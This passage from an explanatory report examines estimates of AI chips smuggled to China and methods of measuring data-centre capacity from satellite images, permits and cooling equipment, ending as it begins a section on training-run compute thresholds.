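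Some smuggling never becomes public, so Epoch AI scaled the cases up by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that becomes publicly known. Its median rate is 25%. Anyone can repeat the division by hand:

| Detection rate | 282,000 H100e, as alleged | 153,000 H100e, after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
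| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Dividing the raw allegations by 25% gives more than twice Epoch AI's median for this route, because Epoch AI reduced the allegations before dividing. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers went to China. For Megaspeed it allowed anything from zero to 50,000 chips, because it trusts press investigations less than indictments. It then applied a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

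At the midpoints, Super Micro falls to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to about 55,000. Adding the ten smaller cases gives 191,000, and 80% of that is the 153,000 in the table. Dividing by 25% gives 612,000, fairly close to 530,000. The shapes of the distributions and doubts about the smaller cases probably explain the difference.

Epoch AI gives the detection range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The median hardly differs (25% against 24.5%), so the choice has little effect on the central estimate, but it moves the low end of the discounted figures from 191,000 to 255,000. The published interval for the diversion route starts at 180,000, which fits the 80% version a little better, though uncertainty about individual cases could also have lowered it that far.

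The detection rate is the weakest input because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI borrowed the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that diversion resembles fraud more than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That seems reasonable, but the detection rate can jump when a case becomes public. Before prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment on 19 March 2026, the public cases came to about half of the present total. Applying a 25% rate the day before would therefore have given about half as many smuggled chips as applying it now, even though the indictment didn't change how many had reached China. The Commerce Department had put a hold on the suspect shipments long before the case became public, and other investigations may now be at the same stage.

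### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to buyers in China through a Southeast Asian intermediary, which the prosecutors call Company-1. Epoch AI believes Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies, so the two largest entries on its list should not overlap.

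News reports usually value the smuggled goods at $2.5 billion. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that figure is what Company-1 bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly say that goods worth "at least approximately $510 million" went to China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up in China, which is why Epoch AI's minimum estimate is half of the purchases.

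The announcement quotes one FBI official referring to "billions of dollars' worth of servers" and another to "hundreds of servers". Epoch AI's figures imply about $31,000 per GPU. At eight GPUs to a server, even the smallest sum, $510 million, would buy about 2,000 servers, so "hundreds" looks too low.

Epoch AI converted these dollar amounts into about 80,000 chips by assuming that half were B200s. At the same price and mix, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100e. A stricter count that converted only that sum and left out Megaspeed would cut the 282,000 to about 59,000.

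The evidence that the scheme existed is much better than the evidence of its size. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the payments passed through financial institutions in New York. The Justice Department also published photographs of what it says were non-working replicas that the defendants set up to deceive Super Micro's auditors and later a US government inspector. If that is true, counting servers by eye in a warehouse proves little, and Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites deserve less weight.

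Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A guilty plea is a statement against interest, so the scheme was very likely real. But prosecutors have not disclosed the details of the plea agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and a plea to conspiracy does not necessarily establish how many servers reached China. The same article identifies Alibaba as the recipient, which Alibaba denies.

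Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Super Micro is not a defendant and argues that the accused deceived it. In August 2026 it announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The finding about buyers is compatible with the indictment because the customer on paper was Company-1. Gerut also notes that an internal inquiry in 2024, when prosecutors say the scheme was already running, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export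 controls or knew of any diversion.

Singapore has opened its own investigation. Its Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

A finished prosecution in Texas shows how far a headline value can exceed the value of the chips that arrive. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) covers Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The US attorney said that agents had stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Epoch AI counts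 only the 1,776 chips that prosecutors believe arrived. At $50 million, those chips would be worth about $28,000 each, a normal price for an H100, so the two figures are consistent.

### Counting sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise openly and reporters can count the sellers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, many of them handling dozens of chips a month. A few weeks later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year.

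For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Both ranges come from the model behind *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The natural midpoint for skewed ranges like these is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ends. This gives about 75 vendors with 1,560 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, while end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 brings the total to 144,000. A simulation will tend to give a higher answer because a few very large sellers can pull the average well above the midpoint.

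The most important figure for 2025 came from the Financial Times, which reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, with B200s making up just over half. The newspaper attributed almost $400 million of the sales to one reseller, Gate of the Era. At the same average price per chip, that is about 9,600 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for a single vendor in that period to 40,000 chips a year to allow for a reseller of this size. The upper end of the resale estimate therefore depends heavily on one newspaper's account of one reseller.

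Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of diversion, and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense because the company supports only authorised products. The Bengali site বং-সময় সংবাদ reports this reply in *মার্কিন নিষেধাজ্ঞা সত্ত্বেও চীনে এনভিডিয়া এআই চিপস $ 1 বিলিয়ন বিক্রি হয়েছিল*. But Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturers' prices, whereas black-market chips should sell at a discount if the lack of support mattered that much. Demand for Nvidia hardware was strong. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips, although some of the others may have used Nvidia chips that their developers bought lawfully.

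### How much the agreement is worth

The two estimates rest on partly different evidence, since prosecutors worked from payments and messages while reporters counted shops. But their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, only weakly confirm each other, because the intervals are so wide that some agreement was almost certain. The diversion interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the resale interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so both include figures as far apart as 250,000 and 1.5 million.

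Five of the twelve diversion cases are also on Epoch AI's resale list, though they come to only about 9,000 H100e. The Financial Times figure may involve a larger overlap. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's servers, and the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China moved in the same months. Nobody knows how many of these servers are the same. The overlap is not double counting, because Epoch AI averages its two estimates rather than adding them, and every smuggled chip should appear in both. But the estimates may agree partly because they count the same servers.

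The averaging itself also pushes the median up, because the distributions for both routes have long upper tails. In each run, Epoch AI drew one figure from each route and averaged them, giving more weight to diversion, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median. Suppose each route had three equally likely answers: 300,000, 500,000 and 900,000. Each route's median would be 500,000, but averaging one independent draw from each would give nine equally likely results with a median of 600,000. The chance of a result as low as 300,000 would fall from one in three to one in nine.

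The interval narrows for the same reason. The combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either route, although combining them adds no evidence. Narrowing the interval would be justified if the two routes were independent measurements, but they share some evidence. It would be more cautious to pick one route at random in each run. The interval would then start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

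Other researchers' estimates are a weaker check than they seem. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two pathways, small lots moved through shell companies and bulk purchases by cloud companies acting as fronts, and extrapolated from known cases. It also found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, where sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they would order only after finding a buyer, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

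Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected 2025 from it. Epoch AI set the estimates side by side, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
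| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed newer hardware. It assumed that H100s and H200s made up about 83% of the chips in 2024, compared with about 67% for CNAS, and that Blackwells made up roughly half in 2025. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is surprisingly narrow for a projection from such an uncertain starting point. All three estimates depend on the CNAS model to some degree, and the CNAS and ChinaTalk researchers also gave Epoch AI feedback, so the three similar estimates together are little more evidence than one alone.

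### What investigators have counted directly

Direct counts are far smaller. C4ADS searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. These went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the average price in the procurement records, about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain about 450 chips.

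C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. However, some examples in its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* may be weaker evidence of smuggling than they appear. One is a state-owned institute's contract for four A100s. The US has restricted the A100 since October 2022, but a reseller in 2025 could have been selling chips that entered China before then. Another is a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded.

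Blackwell chips have needed a licence from the start, so it doesn't matter when they entered China. According to The Vanguard USA, Lava's 32 B300s were among 374 Blackwells on Chinese internet addresses. About 86% of the 374 were in groups of eight, the usual number in an AI server. Lava's caveat about location applies to all of them. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 for illegally exporting B300s to China, so it is plausible that smuggled B300s were available there, but nobody has connected those defendants to the chips that Lava saw.

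The nearly 400 servers that The New York Times identified by serial number would add about 3,200 chips at eight per server. These direct counts total roughly 4,000 chips, under 1% of the 449,000 that Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025. The rest of the estimate depends on allegations, vendor counts and the assumed detection rate. The low count doesn't refute the estimate, since each search covered only a small and unrepresentative set of records.

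### Nvidia's half of one percent

In response to Lava, Nvidia said that diversion in recent court cases came to less than 0.5%. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that this was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. This is a considerable retreat from the company's 2025 position that there was no evidence of diversion.

Nvidia did not say what the half percent is a share of. Epoch AI puts its estimate of 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Its figures also imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production.

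| Amount that reached China | H100e | Share of world stock | Compared with China's legal stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, the explicit $510 million | 29,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Super Micro, the whole $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 0.6% | 12% |
| All public allegations | 282,000 | 1.3% | 24% |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 3% | 55% |

Nvidia's percentage is defensible as a share of the world's stock, counting only the chips that prosecutors have explicitly traced to China. If all of Company-1's purchases had gone there, the percentage would have been slightly too low at the end of 2025, though the world's stock has grown since. But Nvidia then compared the same chips with China's own computing power, and the Super Micro case alone could come to 12% of that. China's stock is the more relevant denominator for export controls, which are meant to limit China's computing power. CNAS estimated that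 smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the model-training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

Court cases also leave out diversion that prosecutors have not found. If prosecutors had found a quarter of all diversion, the half a percent that appears in court cases would imply 2% overall, which is not far from Epoch AI's 3%. Even a share that small can be a lot of hardware. At the end of 2025, 660,000 H100e was about as much as the whole stock of xAI, Elon Musk's company and one of the leading American AI developers.

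## Measuring data centres from satellite images and permits

Estimates of chip sales and smuggling rest mostly on documents and interviews. Large numbers of AI chips also need a building, electricity and cooling, and anyone who can buy satellite images can look for signs of these. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which argues that cooling equipment on that scale is hard to hide.

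Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centres in November 2025. It estimates each site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) and its IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Satellite images are good evidence of a site's existence, size and approximate opening date, but they are poor evidence of which chips are inside and seldom show who is using them.

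### Finding and recognising a site

Analysts usually start with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts as its main leads. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the county on Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's.

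From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation at the same site. The cooling units are boxes topped with fans, placed on the roof or around the walls. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in neat rows beside the building. In the United States, the substation, which takes power from the grid, is typically an open grey yard of transformers and cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. It also notes that these patterns vary between countries, and that operators in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, often put substations indoors.

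The image resolution needed depends on what is being measured. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are good enough to date when land was cleared and a roof was added. Identifying generators and cooling towers takes pixels of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a chiller takes 30 centimetres or less. A recent image of that quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

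Satellite images are easiest to use for dating construction, which can be enough to test a company's claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, the largest data-centre builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that the "steel structures" of its site in Ajman, in the UAE, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 3 April. Builders can do a lot in 18 days, but the metal framing was only nearing completion in late August, which is stronger evidence against the claim. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also pushed back its schedule. In October 2024 it had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April 2025 it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

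Permits provide details that satellite images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough figure for its peak demand. However, Epoch AI cautions that the largest sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

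### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a clue to the size of the computer. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The rest is multiplication and division:

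IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, the server and IT overheads together come to about 1.74. The last divisor is the peak speed of one H100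 in operations per second.

A site with 100 MW of IT power, full of Blackwell chips rated at 1,200 watts each, can hold about 48,000 chips, since each chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74, or about 2,090 watts. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is roughly 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e for the data centre of that name, the largest AI data centre in the world, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. That is about 118,000 H100e per 100 MW, close to the estimate.

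The weakest step is from IT power to chips, because nothing in the image bears on which chips are inside. If the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company had been buying and assumes that they went into service about three months later. A building that Microsoft opened in the second quarter of 2025 is therefore assigned Nvidia B200s. Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much depends on this. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, every building has 79 MW of IT power, but the estimated capacity depends on which generation of Google's own chips, called TPUs, was available when it opened:

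| Building at Omaha | In operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The capacities of the first and third buildings differ by a factor of 2.8, entirely because of their chips. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones, the building might look exactly the same from above.

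The evidence can also be circular. Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so they cannot confirm an estimate of the chips in those data centres. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data.

Readers can misinterpret even a disclosed number if its unit is unclear. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a data-centre database, counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025. It put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for "roughly 110k GB200 NVL72". Read literally, as 110,000 racks, this would mean almost 8 million chips. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who write this way usually mean individual chips. The figure of 110,000 chips agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's formula, which gives about 96,000 if all 200 MW went to computing equipment. But both estimates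 rely on counting chillers, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than on the answer.

### Checking the estimates at Omaha and Abilene

An image of one building at Google's Omaha site shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The site's air permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers conventionally count three gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit figure converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, so the model's estimate was 0.6% below the permit figure.

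This is corroboration, because a satellite took the picture and Google gave the permit details to a regulator for another purpose, but it tests only the cooling capacity. Total cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2, towers of 210.5 MW would suggest at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI credits each Omaha building with 79 MW, so even an accurate measurement of the cooling equipment left the power uncertain by a factor of two. The site's entry doesn't explain the difference, but Google may have installed spare towers or allowed for hotter chips later.

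Epoch AI has direct figures for cooling capacity at only two sites, and reports that its model matched both almost perfectly. In comparisons with less direct references, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These figures somewhat understate the model's likely error, because Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing larger errors in the same reference data. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 100 MW would then have an 80% chance of being between about 71 and 140 MW.

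Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building at the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle and the developer Crusoe have built for OpenAI's Stargate project. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

The six estimates agree fairly well, with the highest only 37% above the lowest, but they may not all be independent. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the site's power capacity and its number of GPUs, so estimates based on each would look like two sources although both came from Crusoe. The cooling equipment is better corroboration because Epoch AI can count it without relying on a company statement. Epoch AI also chose a value near the bottom of the range instead of the average, which would be about 165 MW if the estimates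 were evenly spread. That choice is reasonable if the lower figures come from better sources, but it makes the result partly a matter of judgment.

### The 1.5 GW building at Fairwater

The model can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for a given fan size.

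Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 50% would probably pass the same check, because the figure would still look plausible. Permits or a company statement can establish the type of cooling, and Epoch AI sometimes identifies it from drone video and thermal images.

Epoch AI's cooling model leaves out Amazon's standard data centre design, which has no obvious cooling fans on the outside to measure. These buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips run hotter.

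### Counting turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, observers used aerial photographs to check xAI's gas turbines against its permits. The company had installed the turbines because its first large data centre there, Colossus, needed more electricity than the local grid could supply at once. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines. Photographs taken on 31 March 2025, during a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, showed 35.

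The count was easy to verify because turbines of this kind have cylindrical exhaust stacks and large air filters that analysts can recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists calls the extra turbines a clear violation of the permits. The photographs are strong evidence of the number of turbines, but whether the extra ones violated the permits also depends on the permits' terms. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

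A photograph also can't show how many turbines were running, which matters for both pollution and power, though a thermal image can. Thermal satellites have usually been too coarse for this, but the British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using it to study working data centres.

The local utility serving Colossus had published an annotated satellite image giving one substation's capacity as 8 MW and a planned one's as 150 MW. A third substation, visible in a later image, was about the same size as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it too could supply about 150 MW. That agreed with the utility's statement that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. The later image showed where the third substation was, but the estimate of its capacity relied mostly on the utility's figures.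 Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged widely, from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Analysts have fewer documents to work with in China. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its sources for the Omaha site. For a large campus in Inner Mongolia run by the Chinese company VNET, its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists only satellite images, the cooling model and data on the availability and efficiency of chips. It describes the chips there as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

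The most detailed study of a Chinese site is Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026), which covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out of the power estimate. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, and the model's estimate of their combined IT power was 286 MW.

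Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the study, reports comparison figures of 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The model's result lies between them. The three estimates depend on different equipment, so an error in one need not affect the others, but they all measure the power Huawei built the site to handle, not the power the site uses.

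The researchers looked for motion to decide whether the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the tower fans, which a spinning fan leaves because a satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines these signs with others, such as parked cars and the end of construction, to date each opening. It found three of the four buildings in operation by August 2026. According to a local government notice, officials completed an acceptance filing for the fourth around 23 September. Epoch AI added three months to install the servers and estimated that the building would open around 22 December.

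Epoch AI credits the four buildings with 216 MW, about 76% of the 286 MW their cooling equipment would allow. It assumes that 76% of the server racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area rather than for Huawei's buildings. If Huawei had filled its racks, the three open buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

Epoch AI again had to infer the type of chip. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, and Epoch AI assumed that Huawei filled them with the chips it was selling four months before each building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Cottier and Bye consider this plausible because the 910C count is only 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. The sales figures are also Epoch AI's estimates, so the comparison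 shows that the two estimates are compatible but doesn't confirm either.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the site. If the power estimate were the only source of error and errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 1.4 would imply a 90% interval of about 53,000 to 125,000. The published interval is much wider, so a large part of the uncertainty seems to come from the chips and how full the building is.

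The study's main finding is that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The image accounts for only part of that gap: Horinger's IT power is 170 MW, or 18% of Colossus 2's, and the rest comes from the assumption that its chips deliver about 40% as much computing per megawatt. If the buildings held Blackwells, they would provide about 200,000 H100e. There is no evidence that they do, and Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips. But the two cases would look the same in an image, so satellite pictures of a Chinese data centre can't confirm or refute a report that it contains smuggled Nvidia hardware. Even with Ascend chips, the top of the interval would put Horinger at about 13% of Colossus 2, slightly above the study's "less than one-tenth".

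Visits can answer some of these questions. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's September 2026 tour of Galaxy, a campus that its developers plan to expand to as much as 800 MW. The first 120 MW were ready within a year. The visitors also found a cooling system without central chillers, so an analyst who counted chillers there would get the wrong answer.

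### Planned chips in Xinjiang

A data centre building can also be real even if the chips intended for it never arrive. On 8 July 2025 Bloomberg published "China Wants 115,000 Nvidia Chips to Power Data Centers in the Desert" (title as listed in Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*, 2025). Bloomberg's reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The projects, in Xinjiang and Qinghai in western China, called for more than 115,000 restricted H100 and H200 chips. The Decoder reports that 39 data centres were planned and that the documents did not show how the developers would obtain the chips.

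These documents are good evidence of what a developer intends. A developer that names a chip in an application has put its plan on record with officials, but it may do so to win approval or investment, before it has found a supplier. One Chinese energy company, Nyocor, planned a first phase of 250 H100 servers, about 2,000 chips, which it would lease to a firm called Infinigence AI. This detail suggests a serious business plan, but it doesn't show that Nyocor obtained the chips. US officials doubted that Chinese companies could get so many restricted chips.

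Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed one site was under construction, outside the town of Yiwu in Xinjiang, and puts the number of sites at about 30. The headline replaced "wants" with "secures", although the article describes chips that developers had scheduled for installation and raises the question of whether China can obtain them. A reader who saw only the headline would have mistaken a purchasing target for a stock of smuggled hardware.

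Satellite images could test part of the plan. If each H100 draws 700 watts and the overheads resemble those of a Blackwell rack, 115,000 of them would need about 140 MW of IT power. One government-backed complex near Yiwu was to hold about 70% of the planned capacity, so it would need about 100 MW. A site of that size should have visible cooling equipment. If that equipment never appeared, the plan almost certainly failed or shrank. Its presence wouldn't show that the H100s were installed, because the operator could have filled the building with Huawei chips or left part of it empty.

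The same caution applies to announcements about Chinese chips. TechNode (2026) relayed a report that the developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors in Inner Mongolia, and stressed that this was a plan, not a completed deployment.

### How much of the world the images cover

When it launched, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

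The interval is wide because the share is one estimate divided by another: Epoch AI's total capacity for the sites it tracks, divided by its estimate of all the AI chips sold. The remaining 54% isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. It also applies a lower size limit outside the United States to balance its coverage.

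The gap would matter much more under a treaty that limited AI computing, because inspectors would have to check declared sites and look for undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one part of a system for verifying such limits. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already has a team of imagery analysts. A government that declared a data centre's location and size would give analysts the kind of tip they usually start with.

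Finding an undeclared site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are not well suited to discovering data centres without prior information, because even very large ones can look like ordinary industrial buildings and smaller ones can occupy existing premises. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom it cites, argued in late 2024 that images reveal too little about chips and power to track the spread of computing capacity. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi was more encouraging, but its researchers already knew which county to search and what an Amazon building looked like.

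Using a program to search satellite images of a whole country would also produce many false alarms. Suppose the country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, including 50 AI data centres, and the program recognises 90% of the data centres but wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings. It would flag 45 data centres and 199 other buildings. Analysts would have to examine all 244 more closely, and fewer than one in five would be data centres. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly because it would require a large collection of training images.

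Inspectors could instead compare the chips at declared sites with the total that a country had made or imported, and investigate any shortfall. As with Bloomberg's comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's counts, chips in storage or bad records could explain a gap. The method also requires accurate totals. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is less than 0.4% of the roughly 22 million worldwide at the end of 2025. As long as the share of capacity at known sites could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, comparing totals would not reveal a missing site of that size.

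## How large a training run was: GPT-4, Grok 4 and the legal thresholds

A data centre's capacity limits how much computing its owner can do, but the owner may split that computing among many models, experiments and customers. Leading developers rarely publish the total used for a single training run, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Analysts have to estimate such totals from the model's design and training data, from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the model's test scores.

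The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. California and New York have set thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

### Counting the operations

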